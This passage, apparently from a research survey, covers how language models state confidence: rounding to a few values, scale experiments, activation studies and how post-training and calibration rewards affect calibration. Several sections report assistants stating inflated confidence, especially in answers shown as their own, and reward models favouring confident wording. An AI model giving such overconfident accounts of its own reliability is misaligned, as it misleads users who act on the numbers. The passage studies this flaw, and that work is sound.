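Dai and Wang think the most common confidence number works as a default, since it is well above the share of answers that are right. The gap alone doesn't show this, because a model that evaluated every answer but set all its numbers too high would have the same gap. The numbers also help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88.

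Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found the same thing when models sort texts into categories. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98 percent. It gave 95 percent for more than half its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also kept to a few values, and the clustering persisted when the researchers asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

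### What a cutoff can select

Rounding matters most to someone who uses a cutoff to decide when to act. Suppose an agent has reviewed 100 firms and put the probability of fraud at 80 percent for 50 of them, 90 percent for 30 and 95 percent for 20.

| Alarm if the number is at least | Alarms |
|---|---|
| 80 or any lower number | 100 |
| 81 to 90 | 50 |
| 91 to 95 | 20 |
| 96 or higher | 0 |

Every cutoff from 91 to 95 selects the same 20 firms, and a cutoff of 96 selects none. The wording of the rule can also change the result, because "at least 95 percent" produces 20 alarms and "more than 95 percent" produces none.

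The cutoff is supposed to reflect costs. If a false alarm costs one company 12 times as much as a human check, the formula from *Act or Escalate?* gives a cutoff of about 92 percent. If it costs another company 20 times as much, the cutoff is 95 percent. This agent would raise the same 20 alarms for both companies. For a third company, where a false alarm costs 25 times as much, the cutoff is 96 percent and the agent would never raise an alarm.

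Merdjanovska and colleagues show the same jump in real data. If a user of Qwen3-32B sets aside the 23.6 percent of film-review sentences with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest is 97.9 percent. To reach at least 98 percent, the user has to set aside 39.7 percent, because the next 140 or so sentences all have the same stated confidence and no cutoff can divide them.

These jumps can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often compare methods by plotting accuracy against the share of cases set aside and measuring the area under the curve. If they join the few real points with straight lines, they count cutoffs that don't exist, whereas joining them with steps counts only the cutoffs a user could choose. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods for Qwen3-32B both ways. Agreement among four repeated answers ranked first with straight lines, at 0.808, but last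 with steps, at 0.683. Stated confidence fell from 0.758 to 0.713, and token probability, which takes a different value for nearly every case, stayed at 0.723.

### Changing the scale

If models fall back on familiar numbers, a different scale might produce more informative confidence ratings. Dai and Wang tested this in three ways, by changing the number of steps, raising the bottom of the scale, and using unusual endpoints such as 14 and 86. They always told the model that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant certainty, and they converted every reply to a fraction of the range.

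Their main measure is meta-d′, which comes from psychological research on how well people judge their own answers. They choose a cutoff and find the share of right answers above it, $H$, and the share of wrong answers above it, $F$. Then

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If 84 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones are above the cutoff, meta-d′ is about 1 − 0 = 1. A model that states higher numbers throughout might have 98 percent and 84 percent above it, which gives about 2 − 1 = 1 again. Like AUROC, the measure is therefore meant to capture discrimination alone. Dai and Wang also divide it by d′, a corresponding measure for the task itself. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence contains all the available information about which answers are right.

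The researchers tested five scales and added a seventh model, Llama 3 8B, for this part. The average ratio was 0.70 on a scale of 0–5, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. Every model's ratio was 0.03 to 0.08 higher on 0–20 than on 0–100, while the accuracy of the answers hardly changed. The advantage was the same size for the two models they retested with more randomness in the output.

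The better results on the 0–20 scale are odd. Each step on that scale is five percentage points, so a model that writes only multiples of five on a 0–100 scale already has the same 21 levels. Any improvement must come from how the model uses those levels. Dai and Wang suggest that a long scale offers more opportunities to fall back on a round number, while a scale with six levels is too coarse to express much. Their figures for GPT-5.2 on the exam questions fit this. Multiples of five made up 94.2 percent of its numbers on the 0–100 scale but 61.3 percent on the 0–20 scale, where they stand for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent.

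But part of the advantage may come from how they measured it. They count confidence as high only if it is above a fixed cutoff, either 90% or 95% of the scale's range. Ten whole numbers on the 0–100 scale are above the 90% cutoff, compared with two on 0–20 and one on 0–10, so changing the scale also changes which answers count as high. They leave an analysis of all possible cutoffs to later work.

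ECE also fell on the 0–20 scale, but the size of the drop depends heavily on how the answers are binned. For Llama 4 Maverick on the exam questions, ECE fell from 0.115 to 0.082 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.078 to 0.075 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. GPT-5.2 shows the same contrast. A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but there is still little evidence that it helps.

Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 lowered the ratio for all six models, with GPT-5.2's falling from 0.92 to 0.69. The models kept answering near the top, although a model that follows the instructions should spread its answers downward, since 90 is only three quarters of the way from 60 to 100. The middle 90 percent of GPT-5.2's answers covered about 12 points on the ordinary scale and less than 3 on this one. The fixed cutoff may again account for some of the drop in the ratios, since a habitual 95 now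 converts to 0.875 and no longer counts as high. Starting the scale at 20 made no significant difference.

Scales with unusual endpoints provide the clearest evidence that models favor round numbers even when the scale doesn't run from 0 to 100. On scales of 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79, between 68.5 and 82.6 percent of each model's answers were multiples of five. On a scale of 3–38, only 7 of the 36 available numbers are multiples of five, so a model with no preference would use them about 19 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 used them 58 percent of the time and Qwen3-30B 68 percent. Also, 8.6 percent of GPT-5.2's answers and 21.2 percent of Qwen3-30B's were well outside the permitted range.

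### Where the numbers come from

The experiments with odd endpoints show that the preference exists but don't explain why. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating the human-written text they learn from, since people usually say they are 90 or 95 percent sure and rarely 87. They cite similar patterns that other researchers had described in the training text of GPT-like models.

Dai and Wang looked at token probabilities for evidence that models imitate the round numbers in their training text. Where a model writes its confidence on the 0–100 scale, multiples of five received 92.4 percent of the probability among the leading tokens in Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1 percent in Qwen3-235B. The models' written numbers closely matched these probabilities. But a model set to write its most probable token will nearly always show such a match, wherever the probabilities came from. Testing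 for imitation would require comparing the models' numbers with how often each number occurs in their training text, or retraining the models on altered text. Imitation also does not explain why one model settles on 90 and another on 100 when both learned from broadly similar text.

Another proposal, from Podolak and Verma (2025) in *Read Your Own Mind*, is that a model's stated confidence summarizes the alternatives it has written down while reasoning. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and controlled how long it reasoned, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue when it stopped too early. With no reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.72.

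Writing out some reasoning clearly made this model's stated confidence more informative. Better answers are unlikely to explain much of the gain, because on questions that asked only for a fact, accuracy rose only from 51 to 53 percent while AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

Podolak and Verma then asked a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to read the reasoning, list the candidate answers in it and estimate the probability that DeepSeek would choose each one. A more even spread of probabilities gave a lower confidence score. With the longest reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. They conclude that almost all the information behind the stated confidence is in the reasoning text, and that the model has no internal measure of uncertainty it can use directly.

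The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The two scores correlated at only 0.57, so they often ranked answers differently even though they separated right answers from wrong ones equally well overall. The instructions also told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, so the text contained remarks about how sure it was, which the reader could use. And GPT-4o-mini may have recognized some wrong answers from its own knowledge.

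*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports direct evidence of an internal measure of confidence. The researchers studied Gemma 3 27B, mainly on trivia questions, and had it state its confidence without reasoning first. They examined its activations, the numbers a model computes internally at each token, and focused on those at the line break immediately after the answer. That line break comes before the request for a confidence, so the request cannot influence the activations there.

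In one experiment, researchers copied the activations at the line break after the answer from a question with low stated confidence into a question with high stated confidence. The stated confidence on the second question fell, although its wording and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised confidence, and swaps between two questions with similar confidence had no such effect. The model had therefore computed something like a confidence by the time it finished the answer, and it used this when asked for a number. The activations at the line break explained 38 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the token probabilities of the answer explained 10 percent. These results contradict the claim that a model must write out alternatives before it has any usable signal.

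A model can have an internal signal of how likely it is to be right and still state a confidence that has little connection with its accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of smaller models. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right, then looked for a pattern in the activations that predicted this rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions correlated with the actual rate at 0.80. They found a second pattern that predicted the stated confidence.

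Each pattern is a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which would be 1 if they coincided and 0 if they were unrelated, was below 0.04 throughout the model. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good internal estimate of its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. They then read the estimate from the first direction and pushed the activations along the second until the stated confidence matched, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

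They also found that when Qwen solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the two directions became opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. In DeepSeek, by contrast, reasoning led to an improvement. The results may differ because the Qwen model was a base model with no training in long reasoning.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. The model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7 percent of trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A simple classifier trained on its activations reached 0.805 on the same questions. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training Llama 3 8B to be calibrated mainly changed how the last stages of the model turned its activations into a number.

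The explanation that models map their internal signal poorly to a number is therefore the best tested of the three, though mostly in small models with open weights. Its weakness is that a model may be unable to use an estimate of accuracy that researchers can extract from its activations. Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence from places in Gemma where changing the activations did not affect the stated number.

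None of these activation studies tested rounding. The explanations are also compatible. A model could compute a finely graded signal, lose some of it on the way to the output, and express the rest in the few numbers that people use most, though this combination remains a conjecture.

### A finer scale from token probabilities

If a graded signal does survive until the model writes its number, some of it should be visible in the probabilities of the numbers it didn't write. Two answers may both carry "95", but in one case the model gave that number nearly all the probability, while in the other "85" was almost as likely. Merdjanovska and colleagues recover this difference by averaging over the possible digits:

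$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose the model writes 95. For the tens digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, which contributes 87 (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80). For the units digit, it gave 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2, which contributes 4. The weighted confidence is therefore 91. This is an approximation, because the units probabilities apply only after a 9 and might have been different after an 8. The method works only where the provider releases token probabilities.

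On the film-review sentences, the method increased the number of distinct confidence values from Qwen3-32B from eight to 630. A user who wants 98 percent accuracy now has to set aside 28.1 percent of the sentences instead of 39.7 percent. Averaged over four datasets, the area under the stepped curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the new values mostly break ties and do little more to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

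The weighting did not improve calibration, as ECE was 0.235 before it and 0.234 after. This is because the probabilities describe which number the model is likely to write, and if all the likely numbers are too high, their average is too high as well. For the agent that uses only 80, 90 and 95, the weighted confidence can never fall below 80. If it gives these numbers probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on one file, its weighted confidence is 92. If it gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on another, its weighted confidence is 88.5. If its judgments on both kinds of file are right 75 percent of the time, it is still overconfident by 17 and 13.5 points.

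The finer values let a user place a cutoff between the two files, which the written numbers might not. But the user can only work out where that cutoff should go, and how often the judgments above it are right, by comparing the agent's numbers with known outcomes.

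## What post-training does to token probabilities and to stated confidence

A base model's token probabilities match how often its answers are correct fairly well, at least on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. Post-training usually makes this match worse and can also make stated confidence less accurate. But some kinds of post-training make stated confidence much more accurate. The outcome depends largely on whether the training rewards the model for giving accurate probabilities.

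### Log loss and reward

Pre-training penalizes a model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is the log loss. If a token follows a certain context with frequency $q$ and the model gives it probability $p$, the average penalty is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Suppose "yes" follows a certain question 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent. A model that gives them probabilities of 70 and 30 percent has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives them 94.5 and 5.5 percent has an average loss of 0.91. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

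Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration in Pythia, a family of eight base models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. All eight had an ECE below 0.1 when predicting the next token of ordinary text. In the one model they followed through pre-training, ECE fell early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model can be well calibrated before it is good at predicting text.

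In RLHF, developers use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If "yes" has a reward of $r_1$, "no" has a reward of $r_2$, and the model outputs "yes" with probability $p$, its average reward is $p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2$. This is linear in $p$, so if "yes" has even a slightly higher reward, the average reward is highest at $p = 1$, whatever the true frequency of "yes".

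Developers usually restrain the model by penalizing it for moving away from its starting point. In the standard version, they look for probabilities $\pi(a)$ of the possible answers $a$ that maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability of each answer before this training. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so $r(a) - \beta\ln[\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)]$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

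$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

With two answers, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e$ to the power of the reward gap divided by $\beta$. A base model that gives "yes" 70 percent and "no" 30 percent has a ratio of 2.33. With a reward gap of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.5, training multiplies this ratio by $e^2$, or 7.39, to give 17.2. "Yes" now gets about 94.5 percent and "no" 5.5 percent. This change adds no information about the question, so if "yes" is still right 70 percent of the time, the model is now overconfident by more than 24 percentage points.

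This can happen even if the reward is accurate. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model can't tell which questions are the exceptions. Then "yes" earns 0.7 on average and "no" earns 0.3, a gap of 0.4. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises from 70 to 84 percent, and with a $\beta$ of 0.1 it rises above 99 percent. Real training may stop before it reaches this optimum, but it still raises the probability of "yes".

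### Early results on token probabilities

The first comparisons of models before and after post-training date from 2022 and 2023 and cover models that newer ones have long since succeeded. Kadavath and colleagues studied Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

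This good calibration depended on the model seeing the lettered options before choosing one. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested assistants that Anthropic had made from these base models with RLHF. The assistants' probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but a single adjustment, setting the temperature to 2.5, largely fixed this on three evaluations. A temperature of $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1, so the ratio between two answers' probabilities is also raised to the power $1/T$. In the worked example, a temperature of 2.5 turns the ratio of 17.2 into 3.1, so "yes" falls from 94.5 percent to 76 percent, not far from the original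 70.

A temperature never changes which answer has the highest probability, so it doesn't affect accuracy. The same temperature applies to every question, but training may have distorted some more than others. In the example, a temperature of 3.36 would restore the original 70 percent exactly. But if the base model had been split 50–50 on another question with the same reward gap, training would have moved it to 88 percent, and this temperature would lower it only to 64 percent. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

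OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots calibration on a subset of the MMLU exam questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI also tested both versions on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, where the base model averaged 73.7 percent and the post-trained model 74.0 percent. Post-training therefore seems to have worsened the model's calibration without much affecting its overall ability to answer questions, although scores on individual exams moved by several points in both directions.

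Zhu and colleagues tested separately how instruction tuning and RLHF affected the calibration of LLaMA-7B, a small base model from Meta. Instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, generally made calibration worse. The harm was greatest with Alpaca, a set of examples written by another language model, and smaller with examples written by volunteers. Adding RLHF after instruction tuning did no significant further harm, even after three passes through the data, although many people had blamed RLHF for the results described above.

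Instruction tuning worsened calibration even though it uses log loss, as pre-training does. This is probably because log loss rewards true probabilities only for the text in the training set. If a model sees the same small set of examples several times, it can memorize each answer, and the best probability for a memorized answer is close to 1. Calibration deteriorated as tuning went on, which fits this explanation. On the exam questions, the model tuned on volunteers' examples was better calibrated than the base model after one pass and only later became worse.

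The RLHF result is weaker evidence. Zhu and colleagues started RLHF from the model whose calibration Alpaca had already harmed most, so there was less calibration left to lose. They also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their instruction-tuning runs, LoRA largely prevented further deterioration. Their experiment shows that instruction tuning alone can harm calibration, but it doesn't show that RLHF is harmless when it updates all the weights.

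### Does the loss persist in newer models?

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made the most systematic recent comparison, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested the base and assistant versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, using the token probabilities of the letters A to D. They also separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, which marks each message as written by the user or the assistant.

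| Model | ECE, base model | ECE, assistant without chat format | ECE, assistant with chat format | Accuracy, base model and assistant with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8%, 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0%, 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7%, 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4%, 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5%, 58.1% |
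| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0%, 74.5% |

Every assistant was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. On average, post-training added 0.131 to ECE and the chat format added another 0.027. The increase ranged from 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B. The smaller Gemma assistant got 42 percent of the questions wrong and had an ECE of about 0.42, as would happen if it assigned a probability close to 1 to nearly every answer it chose.

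Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the harm to instruction tuning, but they compare base models with finished assistants, so their figures combine the effects of every stage of post-training. Zhu and colleagues ran an older and much smaller experiment, but they separated the stages.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, studied models trained on human preferences, including with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They attribute these models' poor calibration to "preference collapse". If 70 percent of people prefer one answer to another, a calibrated model would favor it 70 to 30, but training tends to make the model favor it much more strongly. They argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model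 puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

Xiao and colleagues could reverse most of the damage to calibration. Further training on questions and answers from the relevant field, such as medicine, reduced the ECE of several such models from between 0.142 and 0.201 to between 0.024 and 0.065, mainly by lowering the probability of wrong answers. They also argue that a model can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy only up to some level of accuracy. Past that level, training it to score still higher makes some miscalibration unavoidable. To limit this, they sort the model's answers into bins by confidence and add a training penalty that moves its probabilities toward the accuracy in each bin.

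*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) again shows that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B is well calibrated on MMLU, while several post-trained versions are significantly overconfident. It proposes using the base model to correct this overconfidence.

Nearly all this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter and the model sees every option. Open questions are harder to test because the probabilities can depend on the question's wording. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that one answer to each of six paraphrases of a question predicted whether the model was right better than six answers to the same wording. A low calibration error on multiple-choice questions is therefore little reason to trust the probability a model gives to a paragraph explaining why certain accounts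 look fraudulent.

There is also little information about the calibration of the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Outsiders usually can't compare calibration before and after post-training themselves, because companies rarely release the base models behind their commercial assistants.

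### Stated confidence has no simple baseline

Comparing stated confidence before and after post-training requires a number from the base model, which only continues text. After the words "How confident are you?", it may write a percentage, another question, or a reply from an imaginary second person. Even if it writes a percentage, pre-training has not linked that number to the model's chance of being right.

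Researchers can get a stated confidence from a base model by ending the prompt where a percentage should follow. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this with their six base models, asking about each of the four options in turn. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the assistants in chat format, and all six assistants were worse than their base models. But the base models were already very poorly calibrated. Because only one option in four is right, a model that always gave 50 percent would have an ECE of 0.25. One that always gave 95 percent would have an ECE of 0.70, close to the smaller Gemma assistant's 0.71.

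Post-training therefore worsened both the token probabilities, which had been a good signal, and the stated confidence, which was already a bad one. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier finding of Tian and colleagues that assistants' stated confidence was often better calibrated than the spread of their repeated answers. Their models gave a confidence for guesses they had chosen themselves, whereas here three quarters of the answers were wrong by design.

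### Why assistants state high numbers

One cause of overconfidence is the reward models used in RLHF. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models the same response twice, once with a high confidence score attached and once with a low one. All the reward models they tested tended to give a higher reward to the high-confidence version, though to different degrees. The paper also compared language models before and after RLHF and found that the RLHF-trained models' stated confidence was too high on all five question sets.

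Under the KL formula, even a slight preference of this kind can matter. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "70 percent" or "95 percent" after an answer, and the reward model scores the version with 95 higher by 0.5. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, training raises the share of 95s from 50 to 73 percent, whether or not the answers are right.

Assistants are also more confident in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and an answer, placing the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The stated percentage averaged 18 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. When the models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted into numbers, the gap was 27 points. The token probability of "true" was also 16 points higher.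 For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the gap in stated percentages was 11 points.

The model's confidences in the four options also totaled more than 100 percent on average, which is inconsistent because exactly one option is right. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was between roughly 198 and 315 percent when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135 and 243 percent when they appeared as the user's. One of the three measures is the token probability of "true", so these ranges don't describe stated confidence alone.

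This test is partly artificial. For most of the options, the researchers wrote the model's "own" answer into its turn, and the model might never have chosen that answer itself. The prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" in one, "the answer" in the other). But the bias persisted on questions without options, where stated percentages were 17 points higher on an open-ended version of MMLU and 10 points higher on school mathematics. The bias also varied widely between models. On the original multiple-choice test, it was less than 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

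Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. They point out that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, making models more confident in the user's answers. The bias may also have increased the overconfidence that Michael and colleagues measured on HaluEval, where they told models that the supplied answers were the models' own.

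If an agent has concluded, for example, that a firm is committing fraud, its user can partly correct for overconfidence with little effort by starting a new conversation, presenting the conclusion as someone else's, and asking how likely it is to be right. This won't remove all of the overconfidence, as the totals of 135 percent and more for users' answers show.

Another possible cause is the way developers grade answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed influential evaluations in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and argue that their right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. A model trained to do well on such tests should therefore always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing confident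 errors more than admissions of ignorance.

Their argument is about whether a model answers at all, and it applies less directly to the confidence the model states. Right-or-wrong grading ignores stated confidence, so a wrong answer gets the same score at 50 percent confidence as at 99. One would expect such training to leave stated confidence roughly unchanged, and Wang and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for right answers only. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 59.3 to 64.2 percent, while the ECE of its stated confidence fell only from 0.344 to 0.315. On other kinds of questions, ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515.

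### Training that scores the stated number

If the trouble is that nothing in the reward depends on the stated number, an obvious remedy is to score it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method named reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence $p$, and its reward is

$$R = y - (p-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. A right answer with 95 percent confidence earns 0.9975, while a wrong one costs 0.9025. At 50 percent confidence, a right answer earns only 0.75 but a wrong one costs only 0.25.

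If answers of some kind are right with frequency $q$, the average reward is

$$q^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the model states the true frequency. The first is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose probability is easier to state. For an answer that is right 70 percent of the time, the model earns 0.49 on average by stating 70 percent and about 0.43 by stating 95 percent.

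Not every proper scoring rule works in this role. If developers replace the Brier penalty with log loss, the best average reward becomes

$$q + q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

which is 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong but −0.19 for an answer with an even chance. A model can then do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, than by trying. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy prediction task. With log loss, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, and so had an ECE of 0 and an accuracy of 0. With the Brier penalty, it kept making real predictions, was right 34.4 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

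*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* reports a large improvement in calibration on factual questions. Its reward is $2p-p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is the stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward multiplied out. Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5 to 35.8 percent, but ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with the same final accuracy that always stated 35.8 percent would have a Brier score of 0.230, so training did not only lower stated confidence overall but also made it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The share of wrong answers given with a stated confidence above 70 percent fell from 88.6 to 3.9 percent.

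The same researchers also trained a model to mark its doubts while it was still reasoning. They gave the highest reward to right answers without a mark, then to right answers with one, then to wrong answers with one, and they penalized wrong answers without one. On six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a mark rose from 38 to 59 percent. An agent reviewing accounts could use such a mark as a cue to search for a missing invoice before reaching a verdict, although more than 40 percent of the wrong answers in this test still had no mark.

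Wang and colleagues (September 2026) report more modest results for RLCR. They think the main obstacle is that models use only a few high numbers to state their confidence before this training begins. In three recent open-weight models, fewer than 5 percent of answers had a stated confidence below 50 percent. Reinforcement learning improves a model by scoring what it writes, so there are few low-confidence answers to score.

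The KL formula gives a sense of how serious this is. Suppose answers of some kind are right 70 percent of the time, and the model writes "95" after 98 percent of them and "70" after 2 percent. RLCR gives "70" a higher average reward, but only by 0.0625. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, the best the training can do is raise the share of 70s from 2 to about 2.3 percent. Wang and colleagues prove a related result that doesn't depend on a KL penalty. The pressure that one training step exerts on a number is

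$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model writes number $i$, $u_i$ is the average reward for writing it, and $J$ is the average reward over all the numbers. In the same example, the pressure toward "70" is only about a thirteenth of what it would be if the model wrote the two numbers equally often.

They therefore add a stage of supervised training, CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning. For each question, they collect 50 answers from the model and replace the confidence stated in each. The new value is halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own correctness, which counts as 100 percent if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 35 of the 50 were right, a right answer gets a confidence of 85 percent and a wrong one gets 35 percent, so the average over all 50 is 70 percent. They then select equal numbers of examples for every confidence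 value, so that the model learns to use the whole scale. The model learns to state confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning only from those with right answers.

The results below are for Qwen3-8B, which they trained only on mathematics. The top row is the released assistant before any of this training.

| Added training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
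|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

RLCR cut ECE on mathematics by more than half without any loss of accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' averages, AUROC on mathematics also rose, from 0.719 to 0.824. Their description of RLCR as merely moving the model between a few favorite numbers, which they based on one training run in which AUROC did not rise, is therefore too harsh. But stated confidence still responded weakly to difficulty. Between an easier set of mathematics problems and a harder one, accuracy fell by 39.1 points and mean confidence by only 9.7.

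Adding CalibSFT improved both ECE and AUROC, as it did with four other reinforcement learning methods. CalibSFT also helped the model benefit from a finer confidence scale. With CalibSFT and then RLCR, ECE on mathematics was 0.121 when the model stated confidence in steps of five percentage points and 0.086 in steps of one. Even the best combination had an ECE of 0.182 on questions outside mathematics, which is too high for a rule that treats 75 percent confidence differently from 95 percent.

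### Which stages harm calibration and which can improve it

The evidence that post-training harms the calibration of token probabilities is stronger for post-training as a whole than for any single stage. Instruction tuning alone can cause some of the harm, especially when training repeats a small, uniform set of examples. Preference training probably adds to it, as the KL formula predicts and the results for Anthropic's early assistants and the DPO models suggest. The one experiment that found little extra harm used a gentle form of training on a model whose calibration was already damaged.

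Stated confidence depends less on the stage of post-training than on what developers score. CalibSFT uses supervised training, like instruction tuning, and RLCR uses reinforcement learning, like RLHF, but both improved the calibration of stated confidence because they included it in the training objective. Preference training can make calibration worse if the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording. Rewarding only correctness seems to have little direct effect, and the reasoning models that did well on LifeEval suggest that it is at least compatible with good calibration.

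Scoring a model's stated confidence requires a verdict on whether each answer is correct. A program can check answers in mathematics, but nobody may know for years whether a set of accounts conceals a fraud. Where experts disagree, the confidence a model learns to state also depends on whether developers score its answers against the majority's verdict or a randomly chosen expert's.

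## Forecasts of real events

A forecast falls between a trivia question and a suspicion of fraud. The evidence is incomplete, and a model cannot have memorized the answer because the outcome has not yet been decided. Once the outcome is known, researchers can score the stated probability against it without asking experts for a verdict.

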